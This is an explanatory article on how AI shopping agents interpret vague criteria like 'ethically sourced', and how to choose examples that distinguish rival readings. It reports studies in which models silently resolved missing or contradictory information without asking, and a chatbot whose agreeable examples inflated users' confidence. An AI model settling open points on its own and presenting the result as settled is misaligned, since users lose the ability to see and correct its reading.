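# Borderline and distinguishing examples for checking how an AI agent reads a vague criterion

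## What does it mean for an agent to misread a vague criterion?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a multi-step task on someone's behalf. It may search a shop, compare what it finds and fill in the order form, and it also pays in products that several companies launched in the autumn of 2026. People instruct these agents in ordinary language, which can be exact in some parts, such as "one kilo" or "under $20", and vague in others. A person who asks for "ethically sourced" coffee or a "reliable" supplier gives the agent a criterion, a condition that its choice must meet, without explaining how to tell whether a given coffee or supplier meets it, so the agent has to work that out before it can act.

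An agent applies a vague criterion by adopting a reading, which is one definite rule that the words could stand for and that gives a yes or no in most cases. A verdict is a yes or no about a particular case, and the user and the agent can each give one. An agent misreads a criterion when it applies a reading whose verdicts differ from the user's on cases that matter to the task. The conversation may not reveal the difference, since both use the same words. One remedy is to show the user a few examples before the agent acts and compare verdicts. Whether this works depends on the examples and on which rival readings they have to distinguish.

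### How "ethically sourced" turns into a rule

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a kilo of ethically sourced coffee every month. The agent opens an online shop and finds forty coffees. No listing has a field for ethics. Each has a price, a country of origin, some text from the seller and perhaps a logo or two, and outside the shop there are certifiers' registers, news reports and the sellers' own pages about their supply chains. To sort the forty coffees, the agent has to pick something that it can look up and let that stand in for the phrase. Four candidates will do as a running example:

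- C, the certificate reading: the coffee carries a current certificate from a body independent of the seller.
- R, the reports reading: there is no credible report of labour abuse at the farms that grew it.
- P, the pay reading: the growers received at least a set minimum price.
- S, the seller's-code reading: the farms meet the seller's own code for suppliers.

Each of these readings is plausible. A shopper who trusts auditors might mean C, one who has read about children picking coffee might mean R, one who thinks mainly about rural poverty might mean P, and one who is content with a large company's assurance might mean S. The word "ethically" doesn't specify which reading is meant, so the agent may use whichever one it can easily find evidence for. Listings include logos and sellers' statements, but finding the price a grower received usually takes more research, so an agent that works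 from listings could come to favour C or S without anyone having decided that it should.

The agent doesn't have to write its rule down. A language model can judge the forty coffees one at a time, and its reading is then whatever rule its verdicts follow. If the verdicts follow no rule, the user has a different problem, which comparing verdicts on examples may also reveal.

"Reliable" can also be read in several ways. A bakery owner who asks for a reliable flour supplier may mean one that delivers on the promised day, one whose flour is consistent, or one that will still be in business in five years. A mill that opened four months ago and has never missed a delivery is reliable in the first sense, but there is little evidence yet that it is reliable in the third. An agent that can see only delivery records will probably recommend it.

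### Typical, borderline and distinguishing examples

The table gives the verdicts of the four readings on five invented coffees.

| Coffee | C | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-operative with a certificate, a clean record, good pay and a place on the seller's approved list | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Estate with no certificate, proven forced labour, very low pay and no place on the list | no | no | no | no |
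| Estate with a certificate, good pay and a place on the list, where inspectors found children at work | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Family farm with good pay and a clean record, but no certificate and no place on the list | no | yes | yes | no |
| Farm with a suspended certificate under appeal, one unchecked anonymous complaint, pay that reaches the floor only if a bonus counts, and provisional approval from the seller | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear |

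The co-operative and the forced-labour estate are typical examples, cases that get the same verdict under nearly every plausible reading. The estate with the working children and the family farm are distinguishing examples, because two or more candidate readings give different verdicts on each. Neither is hazy, and people who hold C and people who hold R would both be sure about the family farm but reach opposite verdicts.

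The farm with the suspended certificate is a borderline case because even someone who knows all the facts would find it unclear whether the phrase applies. Each reading settles most cases, but its own terms are also vague, and this farm is borderline under all four readings. For example, it is unclear whether a suspended certificate counts as current, or whether an anonymous complaint is credible.

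Ambiguity in a criterion produces distinguishing examples, and vagueness produces borderline ones. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) illustrates this distinction between ambiguity and vagueness, which comes from philosophy and linguistics, with two everyday words. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. "Tall" is vague because it refers to a single property but sets no particular height at which a person becomes tall. Many words, including "ethically sourced", are both ambiguous and vague. For example, a person who has decided that "harmful" means emotional harm can still be unsure whether a given remark caused any.

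The difference affects what the agent can learn from the user's answer. If the user accepts the family farm, the agent learns from a single question that C and S are wrong as they stand. If the user accepts the farm with the suspended certificate, all four readings remain possible, each with one boundary slightly more precise, and the user might well have answered differently on another day. A case can also be both distinguishing and borderline if it is clear under some readings and unclear under others.

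### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose the user means R and the agent applies C. The agent buys from the certified estate where inspectors found children at work. This is a false acceptance, because the agent accepts a case that the user would reject. The agent also passes over the family farm, which is a false rejection, because the user would have accepted it.

False rejections are harder for the user to notice than false acceptances. If the agent wrongly accepts a coffee, the coffee arrives and the user can at least look into it. But the user has no reason to wonder about a farm that the agent dropped from its list, so the agent can exclude a whole class of growers without the user seeing any mistake.

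How much a misreading matters depends on which coffees are for sale. The disagreement rate is the share of relevant cases on which the agent's reading and the user's differ. If C and R differ on six of the forty coffees, the rate is 15%. In a shop where the certified coffees are exactly the ones with clean records, the rate is zero and the agent has misread nothing, even though it has a different rule in mind. That difference may matter in another shop.

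### The phrase in court

American judges have been considering the gap between S and R since 2024. Starbucks prints "Committed to 100% Ethical Coffee Sourcing" on the front of its coffee bags. The claim is based on a supplier code, Coffee and Farmer Equity (C.A.F.E.) Practices, which Starbucks developed with the environmental group Conservation International. The code covers over 200 indicators, including workers' rights and water use, and outside verifiers check the farms, according to Tasting Table's *Why Starbucks' Decaf Coffee Is At The Center Of A New Lawsuit*.

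On 10 January 2024 the National Consumers League (2024), an American consumer group, sued the company in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia for deceptive advertising. The League bases its case on what investigators reported at certified farms, and does not deny that the code exists or that the farms hold certification under it. In 2022 Brazilian officers rescued 17 workers, three of them aged 15 to 17, from slavery-like conditions at Mesas Farm, which had Starbucks certification. At three certified farms in Guatemala, the broadcaster Channel 4 found children under 13 working 40 or 50 hours a week. The League argues that sourcing from such places is inconsistent with what a reasonable consumer understands by the phrase. These farms are distinguishing examples because the answer is yes under S and no under R. The answer under C is less clear, because outsiders check the farms but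 the standard belongs to the seller, and whether that makes a certificate "independent" is a borderline question about C itself.

The courts have not yet decided what the phrase means. A federal judge returned the case to the Superior Court in January 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Starbucks ‘100% Ethical Sourcing’ Case to Remain in DC Court*, 2025). That August, a Superior Court judge refused to dismiss it (National Consumers League, *Legal Victory for Consumers*). The case was still open in January 2026.

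By then two coffee buyers had filed a second suit, in federal court in Washington State. They contend that the label implies coffee grown without forced labour, child labour or unsafe conditions (KIRO 7, *Starbucks sued over ’100% ethical sourcing’ claims, undisclosed chemicals in decaf coffee*). Starbucks replied that the allegations are inaccurate and misrepresent its sourcing and its code. In March it asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that customers cannot sue over mere disappointment with its certification standards (Riley, 2026, *Starbucks Roasts Consumers' Suit Doubting Ethical Sourcing*). On 27 October 2026 the judge was sceptical of that request and suggested that the label, together with the text about supplier standards on the back of the bag, might be enough to mislead an ordinary consumer (Riley, 2026, *Starbucks Coffee Labels Draw Court's Scrutiny In Buyers' Suit*).

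Whether or not the allegations hold up at trial, the suits show that a large seller and some of its customers have attached different rules to the same phrase. It has taken years of litigation just to reach the argument over which rule counts. An agent that takes the words on the bag at face value has in effect adopted the seller's rule.

### Whether language models notice

Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that language models often do not ask what the user means when a careful human assistant might. They use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model produces a single resolution of a term with several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the discussion through which people would ordinarily work out its meaning. In one of their examples, an Iowa school district had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" in 2023. Staff asked ChatGPT about the books in the catalogue instead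 of reviewing each by hand, and so relied on the model's interpretation of the phrase.

They sort the resulting harms into three levels. Some affect the process of thinking, as when people no longer deliberate about what they value. Others affect the output, and others affect shared meanings, as when every model resolves a word in the same way. The output level bears most directly on a shopping agent. One harm at this level is "loss of alternatives", in which the model never mentions the other reasonable interpretations, so the user buying coffee never learns that R was an option besides C. Another is "loss of residuals", in which the model forces a doubtful case into a crisp category, so the user sees the farm with the suspended certificate listed as "ethical", with no hint of doubt. Another harm, "normative smuggling", occurs when the model's own standards replace the user's reasons and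 the result looks neutral. Their examples include hiring tools that take a broad description of the ideal candidate and return a ranked shortlist, and a search for a "reliable" supplier is similar.

Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often models behave this way. They also grant that models must often choose one interpretation to be of any use, so choosing one is not a fault in itself.

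Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues (2026) built the *SCICONVBENCH* benchmark from well-posed computational science problems in fluid mechanics, solid mechanics, materials science and partial differential equations, which they altered by hand. In 570 cases they removed information that a responsible assistant would ask for, and in another 572 they introduced a contradiction. A typical omission is the Reynolds number, which largely determines whether a flow is smooth or turbulent. An assistant that guesses it can run a competent simulation of the wrong flow.

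Each model under test could ask a simulated user one question per turn, for at most 11 turns, and then had to write a final specification of the task. The simulated user was a language model that had the complete original problem and answered only from it. Another model graded the transcripts, mainly on whether the final specification was correct and matched the user's intention and, if so, whether the tested model had clarified every planted problem with the user. The difference between the two success rates is the share of cases in which the tested model wrote a correct specification without clarifying every planted problem.

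All five models showed such a difference. It averaged 8.2 percentage points where information was missing and 14.7 points where the request contradicted itself. The difference was most extreme for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on contradictory equation problems, where it produced a correct specification 31.5% of the time but raised the contradiction with the user in none of the 73 cases. GPT-5.2 was the best of the five at drawing out missing information. It reached a right answer through questions in 52.7% of cases overall, but in under 30% of those on fluid mechanics. The models often failed to ask even though they had been instructed to look for gaps and contradictions and to ask about them.

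If anything, the difference between the two rates understates misreadings, because it counts only the guesses that turned out right. When a model silently filled a gap with the wrong value, which is the kind of guess that resembles buying the wrong coffee, the case counted as an ordinary failure, just like cases where the model asked good questions and still fell short.

The study has other limitations. The grading model agreed with human raters on 87.5% of a sample of 80 cases when judging the final answer, but on only 71.2% when judging whether the conversation had justified it, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap did persist when Somasekharan and colleagues changed the grader, the wording of the instructions and the simulated user. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may ask more questions. A missing Reynolds number also differs somewhat from a vague word,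 because it has a correct value that the user knows and can state, whereas a shopper may never have thought about suspended certificates. Everyday requests may also be easier, as Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved 86.1% of cases in a set of general-purpose ambiguous questions, against 18.2% to 65.6% in the four scientific fields. Still, the results establish that a model instructed to ask can settle an open point by itself and hand over a finished specification from which the user cannot tell that it did.

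### Why confirming a paraphrase can fail

An agent can't check its reading of a vague criterion by repeating the user's words back. Suppose it asks, "You'd like a kilo of responsibly produced coffee each month, for under $20. Is that right?" The user would say yes whether they meant C, R, P or S, so the agent can't learn from the answer which one they meant. The answer does confirm the quantity and the price, which were never in doubt, and that can make the exchange feel more thorough than it was.

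A better paraphrase states the rule: "I'll buy only coffee with a current certificate from an independent body." Some users who mean R or P will object at once. But someone who believes that certificates guarantee decent working conditions hears C, assumes it delivers R, and agrees in good faith. Similarly, the Washington buyers describe taking statements about supplier standards to imply that forced and child labour were rare or absent. To catch the mismatch, a user has to think of a case where the stated rule and the intended one give different answers. Showing the user such a case, like the certified estate with the working children, saves them from having to invent one.

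### What purchasing agents show before they pay

Confirmation in commercial products mostly concerns money. OpenAI launched a payment feature for its agents on 13 November 2026 and promises, in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), a security check for every purchase. Before paying, the user sees the merchant, items, total cost and selected card, and approves with a fingerprint or face scan, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*. OpenAI plans to let users delegate routine purchases later by setting spending limits, product categories and time periods.

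Walmart took a similar approach in October. Its *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) introduced Agent Profiles, which give each outside agent its own place in a customer's account. Customers can choose to approve every purchase or let an agent spend up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. Claude Duet, a background agent that Anthropic released in preview the same day, also buys with the user's approval.

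These controls protect against theft, overspending and the wrong item in the basket. Neither the details listed on OpenAI's approval screen nor Walmart's spending limits show the rule the agent used to decide that a product met the user's description. A shopper who asked for ethically sourced coffee can see which coffee the agent picked but has to guess why the agent counted it as ethically sourced.

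The underlying technical standards have the same gap. The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, lets a user authorise an agent through a signed digital record called a mandate. A sample mandate in its documentation contains the request "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size", names no merchant or product, and turns off the requirement that the user confirm the basket. According to the field definitions in Docs.rs' *a2a-ap2 0.3.1*, a third-party version of the software, that setting allows the agent to buy without further approval once the purchase meets all the conditions, which here include the shoes being cool. The protocol's sample agent does ask the user to confirm a summary first, according to instructions that Arthur Chiao has reproduced on a blog, but the summary describes the item with the same sentence. The current AP2 specification excludes how an agent determines what the user wants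 from its scope. That is reasonable for a payment standard, and it leaves whoever builds the agent to work out how it should interpret "cool".

Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reported a survey by the identity company Okta in which 67% of consumers were unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase without review and 31% were likely to. Among early adopters, however, 62% would let an agent do so.

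Review gives the user one example to judge, the product in the basket, which the agent has already accepted. By rejecting it, the user can expose a false acceptance, but only if they know the relevant fact, such as an inspector's report from Brazil. They can't learn from that screen that the agent left out a family farm.

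## Why do typical examples reveal so little?

An agent could show the user ten products instead of the one in the basket. If the user agreed with all ten verdicts, that would look like good evidence that the agent had understood the request. How good it is depends on how often the two readings differ. Suppose they differ on a share d of the relevant cases, the disagreement rate, and the agent picks n examples at random. Each example has a probability of 1 − d of being one on which the readings agree, so the chance that they agree on all n is (1 − d)^n. The chance that at least one example exposes the difference is therefore:

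1 − (1 − d)^n

With a disagreement rate of 2%, ten examples expose the difference only about 18% of the time.

| Disagreement rate | Chance that ten random examples expose it | Examples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 15% | 80% | 19 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 2% | 18% | 149 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |

When d is small, a 95% chance of exposing the difference takes roughly 3/d examples. The formula assumes a large pool of cases and a user who answers consistently. In a small pool, the odds are slightly better. For example, if two readings differ on six of a shop's forty coffees, ten different coffees have about an 85% chance of exposing the difference, compared with the formula's 80%.

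By the same arithmetic, a user who agrees with the agent on ten random cases can be 95% confident only that the disagreement rate is below about 26%. A rate of 2% may not bother someone who buys one kilo a month, but a wholesaler whose agent sorts 5,000 products would get 100 wrong verdicts. The rate also counts every disagreement equally, though one about a farm with children at work may matter more to the user than a dozen about paperwork.

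### Worse than random

Typical examples reveal less than random ones because the readings almost always agree on them. The d in the formula is the disagreement rate in the pool the examples come from, which is close to zero for typical examples by definition. Suppose C, the certificate reading, and R, the reports reading, differ on 15% of all coffees but on only 1% of typical ones. Ten random coffees would expose the difference 80% of the time, and ten typical coffees about 10% of the time. If the readings never differ on typical coffees, no number of them would expose the difference.

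Typical examples are the obvious ones to show because nobody would dispute them. To illustrate "ethically sourced", an agent might pick a co-operative with a certificate, good pay and a clean record. The user would approve this example whether the agent was judging by the certificate, the pay or the record, so their approval doesn't reveal which of these the agent is using.

### Wason's 2-4-6 experiment

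Psychologists have studied a similar mistake in people since 1960, when Peter Wason of University College London gave 29 psychology students a puzzle. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) describes telling each student that 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule, which the student had to discover by writing down other sets of three numbers. The student noted the reason for choosing each set, and Wason said whether it fitted. Students were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If they announced a wrong one, they could continue until a total of 45 minutes had passed.

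The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students got it right on their first announcement. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced a rule. The most common wrong first answer was that the numbers go up in twos.

The students who were right first time had tried 8.0 sets on average before announcing a rule, and those who were wrong had tried 3.68. The kind of set they tried also differed. Among the 22 whose first rule was wrong, 15 had tried no set that conflicted with the reasons they had written down. A 19-year-old in this group of 22 tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, was told each time that the numbers fitted, and announced that the rule was to add two. These tests could not have shown that she was wrong, since any three numbers that go up in twos are also in increasing order.

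She then announced that the middle number is the average of the other two, that neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount, and that the same number is added each time. These are almost the same rule in different words. She found the correct rule only after 17 minutes. Wason noticed that other students did this too, and suggested that changing the description made them think they had changed the rule. An agent that keeps rewording its reading of a criterion for the user's approval could make the same mistake.

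Critics soon objected that the puzzle was a trick, because 2-4-6 strongly suggests a rule that is too narrow. Wason replied that he wanted to see what people do after the evidence has supported their guess, according to *Peter Wason (1924–2003)* (2003), an obituary by his former students Evans and Johnson-Laird. In a later study, he asked people who had announced a wrong rule how they could find out if they were wrong. Most said they would keep producing sets that fitted their rule.

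Wason advised taking a set that has already received a yes and changing it so that it breaks the suspected rule. For example, 2-4-7 breaks the rule "goes up in twos". If the answer is yes again, the suspected rule is wrong. A set such as 6-4-2 can't refute the suspected rule, because the true rule excludes it too.

An agent that applies C can use this method even if nobody has thought of the right rule, R. It can take a coffee the user has approved, imagine it without its certificate, and ask whether it still counts. If the answer is yes, C is wrong. Two cases like these, which differ in only one feature, form a minimal pair. Language models can also write minimal pairs.

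### When an AI picks the examples

Wason's students chose their own tests, but Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had a chatbot choose them. They recruited 557 people online, showed them 2-4-6, and had them guess the rule over three rounds, with a new set of numbers from the chatbot each time. The true rule this time was that all three numbers are even. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and its instructions about which numbers to show differed between groups.

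| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers from a fixed list | 29.5% |
| Showed sets that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Showed sets that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Followed no special instructions about examples | 5.9% |

The chatbot's ordinary behaviour was about five times worse than a fixed random list chosen without regard to the participant's guess, and it raised people's confidence about as much as deliberate agreement did. The gap between the random list and the ordinary chatbot is large enough to trust, but the gap between sets that fitted the guess and sets that broke it could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for showing counterexamples and much better evidence against relying on a chatbot's ordinary behaviour.

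Batista and Griffiths also give a mathematical account of why this happens. Suppose a learner has seen some data d₀ and believes each hypothesis h with probability p(h | d₀). The learner picks one hypothesis, h\*, and tells the chatbot, which produces a new example d₁ by assuming that h\* is true. The learner takes d₁ for fresh evidence about the world and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Averaged over the hypotheses learners might pick and the examples they might see, the result is:

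E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

A population of such learners is no closer to the truth after seeing the example. Each learner, however, keeps seeing examples drawn from h\* and grows more confident in h\*, whether or not it is true. This can happen even to a perfectly rational learner who is mistaken only about where the examples come from.

The parallel with a purchasing agent is imperfect, because a user who knows what they mean can reject an example, whereas the participants were trying to guess someone else's rule. But an agent that generates examples from its own reading of the criterion chooses cases it expects to pass. If it then treats every yes as independent support for that reading, it makes the participants' mistake.

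### How two readings can overlap

Many psychologists concluded from Wason's result that people look for evidence that supports their beliefs. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued instead that people follow a "positive test strategy", which means they test a hypothesis on cases where they expect the answer to be yes. Whether this strategy can expose an error depends on how the set of cases that fit the hypothesis overlaps with the set that fit the truth. The table applies the five possibilities to an agent's reading and a user's.

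| Agent's reading compared with the user's | Example | Errors among coffees the agent accepts | Errors among coffees the agent excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower | The agent requires a certificate and a clean record, and the user only a clean record | none | false rejections |
| Broader | The agent requires only a certificate, and the user a certificate and a clean record | false acceptances | none |
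| Partly overlapping | The agent applies C and the user means R | false acceptances | false rejections |
| Entirely separate | No coffee satisfies both readings | every one is a false acceptance | false rejections |
| The same | Both apply R | none | none |

Wason's students are an example of the first row. Their guess, "goes up in twos", was narrower than the true rule, "goes up", so every set that fitted the guess also fitted the rule, and only sets outside the guess could reveal the error. If the true rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the same guess would have been too broad, and their habit of testing sets that fitted the guess could have exposed the error, for example with 1-3-5.

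*FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a test for language models, uses hidden rules about meaning instead of numbers. The true rule is again broader than the first examples suggest.

An agent usually can't tell which row of the table it is in, because that would require knowing the user's reading. Klayman and Ha therefore distinguish testing cases that the hypothesis excludes from testing cases that are likely to prove it wrong. In Wason's puzzle these were the same cases, but in the second row the cases that can prove the agent wrong are ones it has accepted. Finding the most useful case for a given set of readings is a separate problem. One measure of usefulness is expected information gain, the average amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty.

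### What a shortlist leaves out

When an agent presents a shortlist, it runs only positive tests, because it has accepted every item on the list. The user can therefore catch a false acceptance but not a false rejection, even if the list is longer or the user reads it more carefully.

Suppose the agent accepts ten of the shop's forty coffees and the user would also accept ten, but only seven coffees are on both lists. The agent has wrongly accepted three coffees and wrongly excluded three others, so the disagreement rate is 15%. A user who reviews the agent's ten coffees can catch the three it wrongly accepted. The user will then believe the problem is fixed, while the agent goes on excluding the other three every month.

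An agent checking its reading must therefore also show some of what it left out. The informative exclusions are those that nearly qualified, such as a farm that met every condition but one, so the agent should choose these over random ones where possible. It certainly shouldn't choose the worst ones, since the user would reject the estate with proven forced labour under any of the four readings.

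Outside the laboratory, people often can't check whether they were right to reject something. Klayman and Ha give the example of a university admissions panel. It can see which of the students it admits do badly, but it would have to admit a rejected applicant to find out whether they would have done well. A purchasing agent can check its rejections more easily when it is trying to learn what the user means by a phrase, because the user can judge a description of an excluded coffee in a few seconds, without buying it.

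### When accepted items are the better test

Klayman and Ha also defend positive tests, and their defence applies to agents. It starts from the probability that a single test reveals an error. For an accepted case, this is the share of accepted cases that are wrong, z⁺. For an excluded case, it is the share of excluded cases that are wrong, z⁻. Suppose the agent's reading covers the same fraction p of all cases as the user's. Then the number of false acceptances must equal the number of false rejections, but the agent has spread them over groups of different sizes. It follows that, as long as there are any errors:

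z⁺ / z⁻ = (1 − p) / p

In the shop, p is 10/40, or 25%, so checking an accepted coffee is three times as likely to reveal an error as checking an excluded one (3 in 10 versus 3 in 30). If only 5% of products qualified, the ratio would be 19 to 1, and finding false rejections by random checks would be very slow. Klayman and Ha think most things people form hypotheses about are rare in this way, such as a particular disease or, by the estimates of their time, planets around stars.

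Accepted cases are the better place to look for errors only if the criterion picks out a minority of cases and the agent's reading covers about the right number of them. If thirty of forty flour suppliers are reliable, the ten that the agent excluded are the better place to look. And if the agent's reading is much narrower than the user's, the accepted cases may contain no errors. This happened to Wason's students. The true rule, increasing numbers, did cover a minority, about a sixth of all sets of three numbers, but the students' "goes up in twos" covers far fewer.

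An agent can ask the user directly how many items they expect to meet the criterion. Klayman and Ha point out that it is usually easier to estimate how common something is than to say what determines it. A user who can't define "ethically sourced" may still be able to say that they expect about half the shop's coffees to qualify. If the agent has accepted only four of the forty coffees, its reading is probably too narrow, and it should show the user some of the other thirty-six.

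How much harm each kind of error does also matters. Klayman and Ha contrast a personnel director, who fears hiring an incompetent person more than missing a good one, with a doctor screening for a dangerous infectious disease, who must not miss a case. Someone buying one kilo of coffee is more like the personnel director, since one acceptable coffee is enough and wrongly rejecting another does little harm. A charity that asks an agent to find every applicant "in urgent need" is like the doctor, so it should mainly check the applicants the agent turned down.

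So a shortlist is often a sensible place to begin. The user's approval is evidence that what the agent buys will be acceptable, but it doesn't show what else the user would have accepted. The mistake is to read more into it than that. In *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, a review of this research, McKenzie makes the same point about Wason's students, who went wrong when they ignored the errors that their tests could not have found.

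### Looking for the opposite

People can learn to test more widely. In *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025) gave 180 people the standard 2-4-6 puzzle, with three chances to announce the rule. They told one group to list the properties of 2-4-6 one at a time, name the opposite of each, and try a set with that opposite. They told a second group to list the properties and try sets that had them, and gave a third group no advice.

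In the group that used opposites, 78% found the rule, compared with 38% of those who only listed properties and 37% of those without advice. The opposites group tested fewer sets per announcement than the group without advice, but took longer. They also tried a descending set sooner. The answer to such a set is no, which draws attention to the order of the numbers. Listing properties alone did not help, so the benefit seems to come from considering the opposite of each property.

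Branchini and colleagues caution that they tested only this puzzle. The puzzle also suits the method unusually well, because the property that matters, increasing order, has an obvious opposite. "Has a certificate" has one too, but it is less clear what case would show the opposite of "treats its workers fairly" and still seem worth judging to the user.

Branchini and colleagues summarise earlier experiments by Gale and Ball in which the choice of opposite made a large difference. In this version of the puzzle, participants had to work out two named categories, DAX for increasing sets and MED for all others. With 2-4-6 as the example of DAX and 6-4-2 as the example of MED, about 75% succeeded. About 34% succeeded when the MED example was 9-8-1, which differs from 2-4-6 in several ways at once, and about 20% when it was 4-4-4. An excluded coffee that differs from an accepted one in price,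 country, certificate and pay would be similarly hard to learn from.

Naming the second category helps by itself. Klayman and Ha note that people in the DAX and MED version tried even fewer sets that they expected to fail. They ran positive tests on both categories, and so tried the kinds of sets that Wason's students had missed. An interface could do the same by showing the user a list headed "coffees I would leave out" alongside the shortlist, so that both get the same attention.

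Language models test their guesses much as Wason's students did. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models up to 45 rounds to discover number rules, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning as separate models. Without special advice, every model proposed more tests that fitted its current guess than tests that did not. Success rates ranged from 6% to 73%, and models that tried more conflicting tests tended to do better. Step-by-step reasoning raised success rates but did not make the models more likely to choose conflicting tests.

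Among the models that reasoned first, instructions adapted from the experiments on people raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. The instructions told the models to think in opposites or to look for two complementary rules. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer current, and the test rules were mostly broad ones, for which positive tests work poorly. Still, a builder who lets an agent pick its own examples shouldn't assume that it will pick ones that could prove it wrong. Adding a line to the prompt that asks for such examples takes almost no effort.

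### Which mistakes follow from which examples

Teachers have a related problem, because they know the concept and must choose examples that leave the learner with the right rule. In 1972, Tennyson, Woolley and Merrill predicted which classification errors learners would make after seeing different sets of examples and non-examples. They varied how hard the cases were to classify, how much the examples differed in irrelevant features, and whether each example came with a closely matched non-example. They expected learners to do best when the cases ranged from easy to hard, the examples varied in irrelevant features, and each example had a closely matched non-example.

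They predicted a particular error for each of three poorer sets:

- Overgeneralisation, or accepting cases that don't belong, when the examples are hard and varied and the non-examples don't resemble them.
- Undergeneralisation, or rejecting cases that do belong, when all the cases are easy.
- Misconception, or adopting the wrong rule, when the examples share an irrelevant feature that the non-examples lack.

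The learners largely made the predicted errors. Tennyson, in *Effects of negative instances in concept acquisition using a verbal learning task*, later used similar variations to produce the same errors in lessons on adverbs for 260 seventh-grade pupils. A pupil who sees "quickly", "slowly" and "sadly" as examples, and "table" and "green" as non-examples, may form the misconception that an adverb is a word ending in "-ly". That pupil will accept "friendly", an adjective, and reject "soon", an adverb.

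Overgeneralisation produces false acceptances, undergeneralisation produces false rejections, and a misconception can produce both. A set of typical coffees encourages undergeneralisation and misconceptions. The coffees are all easy to judge, and the good ones tend to have certificates, high pay and clean records, while the bad ones have none of these. An agent that learned "ethically sourced" from this set could rely on the certificate alone, and a user who checked it against the same set would find nothing wrong. To separate the certificate from the record, the set needs a certified farm with a bad record or an uncertified farm with a good one.

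## How is an example chosen to separate rival readings?

An agent can show a user a certified farm with a bad record to find out whether they go by the certificate or the record. The choice of example is harder with four readings, because each can give a yes or a no, which makes 16 possible patterns of verdicts. Most users will answer only a few questions when buying a kilo of coffee, so the agent needs a way to score each example before showing it. The standard score is expected information gain, the average amount by which the user's answer will reduce the agent's uncertainty about which reading is right.

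### What the score measures

The unit of uncertainty is the bit, and the measure is entropy. If the agent gives each reading θ a probability p(θ), the entropy of its beliefs is:

H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ)

A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, four equally likely readings have two bits, and certainty has none. Let a be the user's verdict on the coffee that the agent shows. The expected information gain is H(θ) − H(θ | a), where H(θ) is the entropy before the verdict and H(θ | a) is the entropy that remains after it, averaged over the verdicts the user might give.

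Calculating this directly is laborious, because the agent has to revise its beliefs for every possible answer to every coffee. There is a shortcut. The total uncertainty about the reading and the answer together is the same whichever of them the agent learns first:

H(θ) + H(a | θ) = H(a) + H(θ | a)

Moving two terms across gives:

Expected information gain = H(θ) − H(θ | a) = H(a) − H(a | θ)

H(a) measures how unsure the agent is about the user's answer. H(a | θ) measures how unsure it would still be, on average, if it knew which reading the user held. Subtracting the second from the first gives the part of its uncertainty about the answer that comes from not knowing the reading.

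The statistician Dennis Lindley introduced the measure in 1956 to compare experiments. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues used the second form to choose which items a person should label for a learning program. They describe searching for the item where the program's overall prediction is uncertain but each of its hypotheses gives a confident prediction, so that the hypotheses "disagree about the outcome the most".

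If every reading gives a definite verdict, H(a | θ) is zero. The score then depends only on p, the probability that the user says yes:

H(a) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The answer to a yes-or-no question gives the most expected information, one bit, when yes and no are equally likely. The best question therefore splits the readings still consistent with what the user has said into two equally probable groups.

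### Six coffees

Suppose the agent assigns equal probability to four readings, C (certificate), R (reports), P (pay) and S (seller's code), so it starts with two bits of uncertainty. It could ask the user about any of these coffees.

| Coffee | C | R | P | S | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-operative: certificate, clean record, good pay, on the seller's list | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0 bits |
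| Family farm: clean record and good pay, but no certificate and not on the list | no | yes | yes | no | 1 bit |
| Hillside farm: certificate and clean record, but pay below the minimum and not on the list | yes | yes | no | no | 1 bit |
| Plantation: certificate and on the list, but credible reports of forced labour and pay below the minimum | yes | no | no | yes | 1 bit |
| Seller's estate: on the list, but no certificate, credible reports of abuse and pay below the minimum | no | no | no | yes | 0.81 bits |
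| Suspended farm: certificate under appeal, an unchecked complaint, borderline pay, provisional approval | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear | 0 bits |

Asking about the co-operative is useless because the agent already knows the answer. Asking about the family farm or the hillside farm gives one bit of information each, and the two answers together identify the reading. A user will accept both farms under R, neither under S, only the family farm under P, and only the hillside farm under C.

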